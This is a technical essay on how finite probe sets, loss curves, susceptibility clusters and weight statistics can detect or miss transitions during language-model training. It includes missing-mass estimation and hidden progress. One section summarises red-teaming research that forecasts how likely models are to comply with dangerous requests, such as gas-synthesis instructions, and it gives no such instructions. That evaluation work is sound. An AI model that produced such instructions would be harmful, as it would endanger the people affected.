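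Ji and colleagues avoided the sampler for part of their analysis by calculating the curvature of the loss directly, for 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. The curvature depends on the text used to calculate it, here strings of nested brackets, so a new probe set requires a new calculation. The text also affected the rank correlation between a component's learning coefficient and the effect of disabling it. At the final checkpoint, this correlation was 0.64 on the artificial strings and 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

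### Do clusters from a small model persist in larger ones?

A cheaper approach is to look for interesting groups of tokens in a small model and use them as probe sets for a large one. Gordon and colleagues provide the closest test, using the 510 clusters they found by grouping tokens with similar susceptibilities in Pythia-14M. They kept the members of each cluster fixed, calculated the same tokens' susceptibilities in five larger Pythia models, and linked each token to its nearest neighbours in each model. They then measured each cluster's conductance. For a cluster that holds less than half of all the links, this is

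(weight of links that leave the cluster) / (total weight of links of its members).

Suppose every token has 45 equally strong links. If an average of 27 lead to other members of the cluster, the other 18 lead outside it, and the conductance is 18/45 = 0.4. If none lead to other members, the conductance is 1.

The clusters had conductances "significantly below 1" in every model from 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, compared with about 1 for random sets of tokens. Gordon and colleagues plot each cluster's conductance but do not give an average for each model, so the size of any decline is unclear.

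A conductance below 1 is also an easy test to pass, because a random set that contains a fraction *f* of the tokens should have a conductance of about 1 − *f*. The average cluster had 976 of the 780,000 tokens, so its expected conductance by chance is 0.999. A cluster with a conductance of 0.9 would have about 80 times as many internal links as expected by chance, but nine in ten of its links would still lead outside it. Such a cluster might mix several unrelated patterns when used as a probe set for the larger model.

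Random sets are also a weak control, because many clusters consist mostly of one token. Random occurrences of the same tokens would be a better control, as in the comparison with sparse autoencoders. All the models share a tokenizer and were trained on the Pile, so the test provides little evidence about transfer to another model family.

When Gordon and colleagues searched for new clusters in the larger models, they found fewer:

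| Size of the Pythia model | Clusters | Components measured |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 510 | 32 |
| 31 million | 358 | 56 |
| 70 million | 254 | 56 |
| 160 million | 311 | 158 |
| 410 million | 241 | 410 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 | 410 |

They suggest that sampling is harder in larger models, that distances are noisier with more components, and that clusters may be less distinct in a model that responds to more patterns. Most of the patterns found in the larger models had already appeared in Pythia-14M. The larger models surely have skills that the smallest one lacks, so the search probably missed them. The tokens came from the same 13 datasets, which may also contain too few examples of the harder skills.

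### Skills that the small model never acquires

If a small model never learns a skill, the tokens that need it will not stand out from the others or form a cluster, however much text is added. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* leaves out Pythia models below 410 million parameters because they performed so poorly on its tasks. Even 7 billion parameters can be too few. Chan and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 never learned to compare countries by their actual areas, but the 13-billion-parameter version did.

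Clusters from a small model are most likely to be useful for finding early transitions in a large one, since patterns easy enough for the small model are probably among the first the large model learns. For later transitions, it makes more sense to find clusters using the large model's final checkpoint. At the published price, this would be a one-time cost of about $5,000 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The researcher could then track the loss on each cluster across all earlier checkpoints using only forward passes. This method would still miss a skill that the model acquired and later lost.

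*Patterning in Practice* gives some evidence that data chosen with susceptibilities can carry over to a larger model. Its weights for training examples, calculated on Gemma 2 9B, also reduced bias towards long and heavily formatted answers in the 2B and 27B versions, and partly in Llama 3.1 8B. But the weights came from a single finished model and were meant to change a known bias, which is a different task from finding an unknown transition partway through training.

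### Small test sets chosen from models' scores

Diagnostic datasets can also become expensive when there are many checkpoints, and several methods choose a few informative items from a large benchmark. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) chooses different items for models of different ability. It draws on item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a standard version, the probability that a model with ability θ answers item *i* correctly is

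*P*ᵢ(θ) = σ(*a*ᵢ(θ − *b*ᵢ)),

where *b*ᵢ is the item's difficulty and *a*ᵢ is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. The information that the item gives about θ is *a*ᵢ² · *P*ᵢ · (1 − *P*ᵢ), which is greatest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. An early checkpoint therefore gets easier items than a late one.

The paper tests this on 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters. In all six reported comparisons, the method produced training curves with lower total variation than random subsets did, in one case 6.3 instead of 49.7. Total variation is the sum of the absolute changes between consecutive checkpoints. A curve that rises from 20% to 80% without falling has a total variation of 60 points whether it rises gradually or in one jump. A low value therefore indicates few reversals, but it does not show that a jump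 occurs at the right step.

Choosing new items at each checkpoint also means that differences in difficulty no longer cancel exactly, as they do with a fixed probe set. The comparison then depends on the estimated difficulties being right for every checkpoint. They could be wrong after a transition that makes a whole group of hard items easy at once.

A subset that ranks finished models perfectly can still miss transitions during training. For example, a hypothetical benchmark has 500 addition problems, which every finished model solves, and 500 division problems, which only some solve. The addition problems don't help rank the models, so an efficient subset would leave them out. Its curve would stay flat while a model learned to add, although the full benchmark would clearly show the change.

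*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) chooses items by the cognitive demands of each question. It criticizes methods that use existing models' scores to choose items for making the "fragile assumption" that future models will fail in similar ways. Choosing by cognitive demands could help a subset cover skills that every finished model has, but the method is meant to estimate a model's performance efficiently, not to identify when it changes.

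Smaller finished models are poor substitutes for checkpoints. *EvoLM* (2025) compares models fully trained on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same token counts in a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints consistently scored lower, so item difficulties estimated from finished models may not apply to checkpoints.

The best way to score an item can also change with model size. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) examined checkpoints of 26 models with 2 billion parameters on 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. For small models, measuring the probability of the answer as a continuation of the text was most informative. For larger models, multiple-choice questions scored by accuracy were increasingly competitive. Using several prompts, each with five worked examples, was informative throughout. A researcher can therefore be more confident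 in reusing a small model's prompts on a large model than in reusing its scoring method.

None of these results shows that a subset preserves the timing of changes. The ten-seed Pythia runs of van der Wal and colleagues would allow a direct test. One could choose a subset using five seeds, then use both the subset and the full benchmark to find when the changes occur in the other five. The differences would show how much timing information the subset loses.

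### What remains untested at frontier scale

Published studies of large models each cover part of the problem. Researchers have estimated whole-model learning coefficients for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for every head of a 1.4-billion-parameter model at one checkpoint. The work on the 9-billion-parameter reward model also used only one checkpoint, the finished model, and the largest model in POLCA's tests had 40 million parameters.

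None of these studies shows that clusters from a small model change at predictable times in a frontier model, or that they cover the skills that matter there. The studies also don't show that susceptibilities or data-refined LLCs can locate a transition in such a model. Baker and colleagues see no theoretical or practical obstacle to reaching 10 billion parameters, but the cost grows with model size and the number of heads. If the cost per head rose in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 70 billion parameters and 5,000 heads would cost about $3.3 million per checkpoint. Measuring only 100 heads would reduce this to about $65,000, but the researcher would first have to know which 100 to choose.

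## Can a finite probe set rule out transitions that nobody saw?

A researcher whose curves are all smooth may want to conclude that the model went through no sudden change. The curves alone don't justify this, because a transition can escape a probe set in four ways:

| Why nobody saw it | Example | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| No item needs the skill | The probe set contains no chess games | Text that does |
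| Too few items need it | A dozen chess moves among 780,000 tokens | More chess, plotted separately |
| The change does not yet affect the outputs | The weights that will predict moves are growing, but the predictions are no better | Measurements inside the model |
| The change begins and reverses between checkpoints | The model treats chess notation differently for 300 steps | Closer checkpoints, or statistics logged during training |

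Adding more text to the probe set doesn't help detect a change that reverses between checkpoints. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) estimates when skills appear in ten training runs of each Pythia size. It places each skill midway between the first checkpoint that gives the right answer and the checkpoint before it, which assumes that a model keeps a skill once it has it. The paper reports that this held in practice, but the check could cover only the saved checkpoints. The training loss can help reveal some of these changes because a run computes it at every step. If developers log it separately for each source of text, a brief change that affects a lot of code will show up even when no checkpoint falls within it.

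### How likely is a sample to contain no example?

Suppose that a skill matters for a fraction *p* of the tokens in the probe distribution. The probability that *N* independent tokens include no example of it is

(1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ e^(−*pN*).

Gordon and colleagues found their 510 clusters with 780,000 tokens. For independent tokens, a sample of that size gives:

| How often text uses the skill | Expected number of examples | Chance of no example |
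|---|---|---|
| Once per 100,000 tokens | 7.8 | 0.04% |
| Once per million tokens | 0.78 | 46% |
| Once per 10 million tokens | 0.078 | 92% |

Now suppose that the researcher checks all 780,000 tokens and finds no example. Setting (1 − *p*)^*N* to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

*p* < −ln(0.05) / *N* ≈ 3/*N*.

This is about 4 per million. The Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens, so at that rate their training text could still contain over a million uses of the skill.

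The bound applies to one skill that the researcher named before looking. If 1,000 different skills each occur at that frequency, on average about 50 will be missing from the sample.

It also depends on the tokens being independent, but uses of a real skill tend to cluster within documents. A document with one chess move usually has many. Suppose the 780,000 tokens come from 780 documents of 1,000 tokens each. If the skill still averages one use per million tokens but appears 20 times in each document that uses it, only one document in 20,000 uses it, and the chance of missing it rises from 46% to 96%. In this case the researcher should count documents instead of tokens. Finding no example in 780 documents shows only that fewer than about 0.4% of documents contain one.

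A single example is rarely enough to detect a transition. A pattern must occur at least once per 28,000 tokens to have a 95% chance of supplying the 20 tokens required for a cluster. A loss curve can work with fewer tokens. In the earlier calculation with Miller's formula, eight affected tokens were enough in principle, and a skill used once per 59,000 tokens has a 95% chance of supplying them. But someone has to pick those tokens out, because the same change would shift the average over the whole sample by only 1.5% of a standard error.

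All these figures apply to the distribution the sample was drawn from. A skill used only in parts of the Pile outside the 13 sampled subsets has zero frequency in that distribution, so drawing more tokens the same way would never reveal it.

### Estimating the unseen from skills seen once

The 3/*N* bound is for one named skill. One can also estimate the total share of text that depends on any skill missing from the sample. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, is

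(number of skills that appear exactly once) / *N*.

For example, a researcher labels 20 tokens by the skill required to predict each one. Eight require subject–verb agreement, five require closing brackets, three require copying names, two require dates, one requires a rhyme and one requires a currency conversion. Two skills appear only once, so the estimated probability that the next token requires a skill not yet in the sample is 2/20, or 10%.

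This works because we can treat a randomly chosen one of the 20 tokens as the last to arrive. That token added a new skill only if no other token shares its skill, which is true of two of the 20.

With so few tokens, the estimate is very rough. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) cites a bound of 1/*n* on the mean squared error for *n* tokens, so the typical error is at most about 1/√*n*. That is 22 percentage points for 20 tokens and 0.11 points for 780,000. An error of 0.11 points is small by most standards, but in a set of 300 billion tokens it amounts to 340 million tokens.

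The estimate tends to be slightly too high, because some ordinary skills happen to appear only once. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026), which applies the same ratio to software testing, considers this the right direction of error when deciding whether to release a program. The paper's claim that the ratio never understates the risk holds only in its idealized model. If every skill in a real sample appears at least twice, the estimate is zero, even though other skills may exist.

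Good–Turing also estimates only the total probability of unseen events. A total of 10% could come from one common skill that the sample missed by chance, or from thousands of rare ones. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) addresses the separate problem of bounding the probability of each unseen event.

The method requires independent draws, but neighbouring tokens depend on each other. *Just Wing It* (2024) offers an estimator for sequences in which each item depends on the one before. It reports that earlier work had shown Good–Turing to succeed on them only under restrictive conditions. Drawing one token per document avoids most of the problem.

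A harder requirement is that every token needs a label. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) studied a case where labels are available. They asked language models 30,000 times to list 20 mathematical theorems, checked the names against reference works and merged different names for the same theorem. One version of ChatGPT-4o produced 702 theorems, and they used a smoothed form of Good–Turing to estimate that it could produce 1,189 in total.

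Their results also show how unreliable such estimates can be. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, they estimated 1,234 unseen anatomical diseases but only 417 unseen diseases of all kinds. Since the second figure should include the first, they cannot both be right. One likely cause is that the team extrapolated to a further 100 times as many answers as they had collected. The 20 theorems or 50 diseases in one answer are also not independent, because a model avoids repeating itself within a list.

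Most skills in ordinary text have no reference work to check against. If clusters are used as labels instead, a procedure that discards groups of fewer than 20 tokens cannot identify a skill that appears only once. A Good–Turing estimate based on those clusters would therefore be zero, however much the sample had missed.

### Can finitely many inputs constrain the rest?

For any checkpoint *w* and any finite probe set *D*, one can in principle build a second model *w*′ that gives the same outputs as *w* on *D* and arbitrary outputs elsewhere, for example by storing *w*'s outputs on *D* in a lookup table. Every statistic that depends only on the outputs for *D* is then the same for both models. Repeating this at each checkpoint gives two training histories with identical curves, only one of which contains a transition.

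Without further assumptions, agreement on finitely many inputs does not constrain behavior on other inputs. A larger probe set doesn't change this in practice, because the Pythia vocabulary allows about 10^47 contexts of just ten tokens.

This argument is consistent with the 3/*N* bound, which also assumes that the inputs are random draws from *q* and that the two models were fixed before the draw. If two such models agree on all *N* inputs, then with 95% confidence they differ on less than a fraction 3/*N* of *q*. They may differ in any way within that fraction, and on any text that *q* never produces. The lookup-table model breaks the second assumption because its builder chose it after seeing *D*.

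Even when items are drawn at random, no method can guarantee, for every distribution, an estimate of the unseen items' total probability whose error is small compared with that probability. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) shows this with pairs of distributions that, with a probability that does not shrink to zero, produce exactly the same sample, even though the total probability of the unseen items differs between them by a fixed factor. No estimator can determine from such a sample which value is right. Good–Turing can guarantee only that its error is a small share of all text.

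The choice of prompts can matter as much as the choice of text. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) trained generative models and prompted them for samples from classes outside their training data. Ordinary prompts failed until late in training, but changing the models' internal activations or exaggerating the prompt produced the right samples from about step 6,000 in all five runs. When the team put the module that processes the prompt from the final checkpoint into earlier ones, ordinary prompts worked from about the same step. This is good evidence that the rest of the model already had the ability by then, so a curve based on ordinary prompts would have dated it far too late.

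Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, concludes that failing to elicit an ability with one prompt doesn't show that it is absent under another. He proposes searching for prompts by gradient descent on the input vectors. Gradient descent can stop at a poor solution, so his claim that nothing in a model can stay hidden from this search is too strong. A powerful enough search may also teach the model the ability instead of revealing it, so a useful control is to run the same search on an untrained model.

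### Does structure in the model or the data fill the gap?

The best reply to the lookup-table argument is that training doesn't produce arbitrary lookup tables. Real models reuse their parts, the frequencies of skills may follow a regular pattern, and a useful new mechanism may affect many kinds of text at once. Any of these would let a finite sample support some conclusions about what it left out.

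If most skills use the same internal representations, a big reorganization should be visible on almost any text. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* supports this for its three broad phases, which appeared across different datasets, numbers of samples and, in the OLMo-2 1B model, text lengths. However, *Spectral Lens* (2026) found that such phases were clearest at intermediate batch sizes and often disappeared at very small and very large ones, so it does not treat them as a universal feature of training. For a model that does show the phases, smooth curves on a few varied probe sets are decent evidence against another change on that scale. They are no evidence against a change in one rare skill, or against a switch between rules that give the same answers on ordinary text, as in the question experiments of Qin and colleagues.

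Ecologists have a similar problem when they use the species in one sample to predict how many new ones a larger sample would contain. In *Estimating the number of unseen species*, Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015) proved that, without assumptions about the species' frequencies, accurate prediction is possible only if the larger sample is at most on the order of log *n* times the size of the first, where *n* is the size of the first sample. For a sample of 780,000 tokens, log *n* is about 14, but Pythia's training text was about 385,000 times as large as that sample.

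Predicting further ahead takes an assumption such as a power law. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) then estimates the number of new species as

*S* · ((1 + *r*)^α̂ − 1),

where *S* is the number of species seen so far, *r* is the size of the additional sample relative to the first, and α̂ is the share of the *S* species that appeared exactly once. If a sample contains 1,000 skills and 400 of them appear once, then α̂ is 0.4. A sample ten times as large in total (*r* = 9) should contain about 1,500 more.

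For language models, the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues proposes such a power law, and their scaling exponent of 0.083 implies a very long tail of rare skills. If the law held exactly, with no limit on the number of skills, about 39% of all text would depend on skills missing from a sample of 780,000 tokens. Halving that share would take about 8,500 times as many tokens. Many of the missing skills would be too rare for a given model to learn, so they would never cause a transition. But if the model learned the million most common skills, the learned skills missing from the sample would still account for about 9% of text. A power law would therefore let us bound the share of text that depends on missed skills, but the bound would be large, and the evidence that real skills follow such a law is weak.

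If every important transition lowered the loss by at least 0.5 nats on at least 1% of tokens, a moderately large probe set could rule out important transitions that nobody saw. The formation of induction heads met this standard easily, since it produced a visible bump in the average loss. Gordon and colleagues also describe networks of related clusters, such as the separate clusters for the opening bracket, tag name, attributes and closing tag in web-page code. A change in how the model handles tags might affect them all, but the team linked the clusters by how they occur together in text, not by watching them change together.

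Other changes spread much less. POLCA found a group of places where the next word is "to" or "from", and the group's step was not visible in ordinary loss. The disagreements between Pythia seeds on individual questions also suggest that many items are only loosely connected. The skill-dating study found that the same skill can emerge at different times in different runs. Those runs could provide a direct test, because if a transition's effects spread widely, a run that acquires one skill early should also acquire related skills early.

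### Forecasting rare behaviours from near misses

Two finished models may both refuse every dangerous request in a test, while one of them comes much closer to complying. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such near misses to predict failures that a small test doesn't contain.

For each query, they estimate the probability *p* that the model produces a specified behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a poisonous gas. They then transform it into a score,

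ψ = −log(−log *p*),

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, with ψ on one axis and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high on the other. Extending the line predicts the highest score among many more queries. The justification comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample.

For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a *p* of 0.1% and the riskiest in 1,000 has a *p* of 1%. Then −log *p* has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the straight line continues, each further tenfold increase in queries lowers −log *p* by a third of its current value. The riskiest query would then have a *p* of about 4.6% in 10,000 queries and 13% in 100,000.

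Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with up to 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The figure was 72% across all settings. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve for ψ. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the forecasts are still useful for events that never appeared in the test.

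*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar success. It used 30% of 7,725 prompts (309 harmful queries with 25 paraphrases each) to predict the worst case among the rest. This is an easier test, because the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the set used for the prediction. It would be easier still if paraphrases of the same query were in both sets.

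The same approach could rule out a transition only if the researcher could name the behaviour, score near misses on a graded scale, and draw queries from the same distribution as the text of interest. Jones and colleagues did not test a change of distribution, and their largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, while going from 780,000 tokens to 300 billion covers more than five. They also studied finished models, so a researcher would have to repeat the forecast at every checkpoint. Even then, near misses appear only when a skill has begun to affect the model's outputs.

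### Progress that the outputs do not show

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied a task where a network makes steady progress for a long time without its answers improving. The input is a string of *n* random bits, and the network has to report whether an even or odd number of *k* particular bits are 1. Finding only some of the relevant bits doesn't help. If *k* is four, a network that uses three of them is right half the time, because the fourth reverses the answer in half of all cases.

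Many kinds of network, including transformers, solved small versions of the task after a long plateau. Two results suggest that they didn't find the solution by chance. If they had, a few runs should have succeeded almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. The time to success also depended mainly on the initial weights and hardly at all on the random order of the examples.

The explanation is in the gradient. Even at the start of training, the average gradient differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits, so each update strengthens the right weights a little. Barak and colleagues could work this out exactly for a simplified network that multiplies *k* sums together. Each sum covers its own group of bits, and one bit in each group is relevant. If all weights start at 1 and training follows the exact average gradient, the irrelevant weights stay at 1 and each relevant weight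 *u* grows according to

d*u*/d*t* = *u*^(*k*−1).

With *k* = 4, the solution is *u* = 1/√(1 − 2*t*). For groups of 100 bits, one can calculate the error rate that goes with each value of *u*:

| Share of training time elapsed | Relevant weights | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 49.97% |
| 80% | 2.2 | 49.97% |
| 90% | 3.2 | 49.5% |
| 99% | 10 | 39% |
| 99.9% | 32 | 0.3% |

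Halfway through, the relevant weights have grown by 41%, but a researcher would need about 2.4 million test examples for the improvement in error to equal even one standard error. The progress does change the outputs, but by far too little to detect with any reasonable probe set.

Barak and colleagues revealed the hidden progress in ordinary networks by plotting the largest change in any weight since the start of training. The plot requires no test examples, and it looked different when the network trained on random answers, so it reflected more than how long the network had trained.

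Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found something similar in a small transformer with one attention head, which they trained to add neighbouring numbers in a list. Between steps 50 and 150 the loss hardly moved, but the share of attention on the numbers that matter for each answer rose noticeably. To test whether attention was the bottleneck, they multiplied the attention on those numbers by 10 during training, which shortened the plateau. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened the plateau. Starting with the final attention weights also made training much faster, while starting with the final feed-forward weights did not.

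During the plateau, the model at first tended to repeat the same number, but this became less common before the loss dropped. A different statistic on the same probe set can therefore sometimes reveal the change.

The evidence for language models is weaker. Gopalani and Hu found the early repetition in Pythia and OLMo, along with a related collapse in which the internal representations of different tokens become nearly parallel. They did not show that useful attention patterns develop unseen in those models, and their attention measure requires knowing the right pattern in advance. The closest evidence from natural text comes from Hoogland and colleagues, who found that heads that later became induction heads connected with the first layer thousands of steps before their attention patterns changed. More such cases seem likely, but nobody knows how common they are.

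### Do statistics of the weights avoid the problem?

A statistic computed from the weights alone uses no probe text, so gaps in a probe set can't cause it to miss a skill. It can also change before the outputs do, as in the parity task. But it reduces millions of weights to a few numbers, and a transition can leave those numbers unchanged.

Singular values are a clear example, since they hardly changed when Borodin and colleagues trained models further on mathematics. Garbers (2026), in *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, measured the scale and singular values of the weights in eleven pretrained GPT-2-type models and found shared patterns across layers. He then initialized new models with the same patterns, but they showed no corresponding advantage, so the patterns capture little of what the pretrained models had learned.

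*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) describes how the distribution of singular values typically changes from random-looking to heavy-tailed, and cites evidence that the tail's shape predicts a model's performance. Borodin and colleagues conclude from their own runs that a heavy tail is necessary but not sufficient for better performance. The appearance of the tail may help date a broad stage of training, but it doesn't identify a skill.

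Combining several statistics helps only partly. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) computed 14 statistics, including norms and the spread of singular values, and used a hidden Markov model to sort checkpoints into states. In 40 runs of a transformer learning modular addition, different paths through the states were associated with earlier or later generalization. But the model's sudden memorization of the training examples happened entirely within the first state, so someone looking only for boundaries between states would have missed it.

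The method can also produce boundaries where nothing sudden happens, because a hidden Markov model has to describe a gradual rise as a series of steps. In 40 runs of an image classifier, training was smooth and the norms of the weights kept rising, yet every run passed through the same states in the same order. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) adds a check. It fits states to the weights of separate models trained on successive periods of changing data, then tests whether the models do better on other periods in the same state than on periods across a boundary. They did, so those states were related to the models' behaviour. The test needs data, however, so researchers still have to choose a probe set.

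Differences between two sets of weights may contain more information. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses them to find out what fine-tuning added to a model without access to the fine-tuning data. But fine-tuning usually has a narrow purpose. The difference between two checkpoints of a pretraining run mixes the effects of everything the model learned between them, and a rare skill may contribute very little to it.

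### Do clusters find what nobody thought of?

Unsupervised clustering doesn't require naming a skill in advance. Many of the 510 clusters, such as the commas between email addresses, probably wouldn't appear on a list of skills to test. But clustering still requires text that uses the skill, and usually many examples.

Gordon and colleagues note that some sparse autoencoders trained on 8 billion data points. A pattern that occurs once per million tokens would appear about 8,000 times in that much text, compared with 0.78 times on average in their own sample. A researcher could therefore use an autoencoder to find groups in a much larger collection, then track the loss on those groups.

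Clusters also depend on what the checkpoint has learned. Repeating the search at several checkpoints would help catch skills that the model later lost, but it takes more compute and still cannot find a pattern that the sample lacks. The number of clusters is also not a count of skills, because the method puts each token in only one cluster even when several patterns explain it.

### Negative claims that the evidence can support

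"The model had no other transitions" is not something a probe set can establish. Narrower claims are possible if they state what the researcher measured and how large a change would have escaped:

| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| None of 2,000 randomly chosen code files uses this construction, so with 95% confidence fewer than 0.15% of such files do | Random sampling of files and a reliable way to recognize the construction |
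| Between saved checkpoints, the average loss on this distribution never fell more than 0.005 nats faster than its trend | An error estimate that allows for documents and for the number of comparisons |
| Accuracy on this grammar test never changed by more than two points between neighbouring checkpoints | Items that exclude shortcuts, and enough of them |
| If skill frequencies follow this power law, skills missing from the sample account for about 9% of text | Evidence for the power law and for the number of skills the model can learn |
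| The norms of the weights show no abrupt change | Only the weights, but it leaves open whether behaviour changed |

The claim about average loss also limits how many tokens a single new skill could have affected. If no other change raised the loss, a skill that lowers the loss by 0.5 nats on the tokens it affects could have appeared between two checkpoints only if it affects at most 1% of tokens, and most skills affect fewer than that.

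A researcher can also measure how often the whole procedure misses a transition by planting artificial skills, which means adding text that teaches them to the training mixture at known frequencies. Someone who doesn't know what the skills are then searches the checkpoints for transitions. If that person finds all 20 planted skills, the procedure detects at least 86% of skills of that kind, with 95% confidence. A model may not learn a planted skill, as happened with the smallest dose of added sentences in the experiments of Chan and colleagues, so the test should count only skills that the finished model has learned. The planted skills also need to be about as difficult as natural ones, since a procedure that detects when a model learns a fixed password may still miss a change in its grammar.
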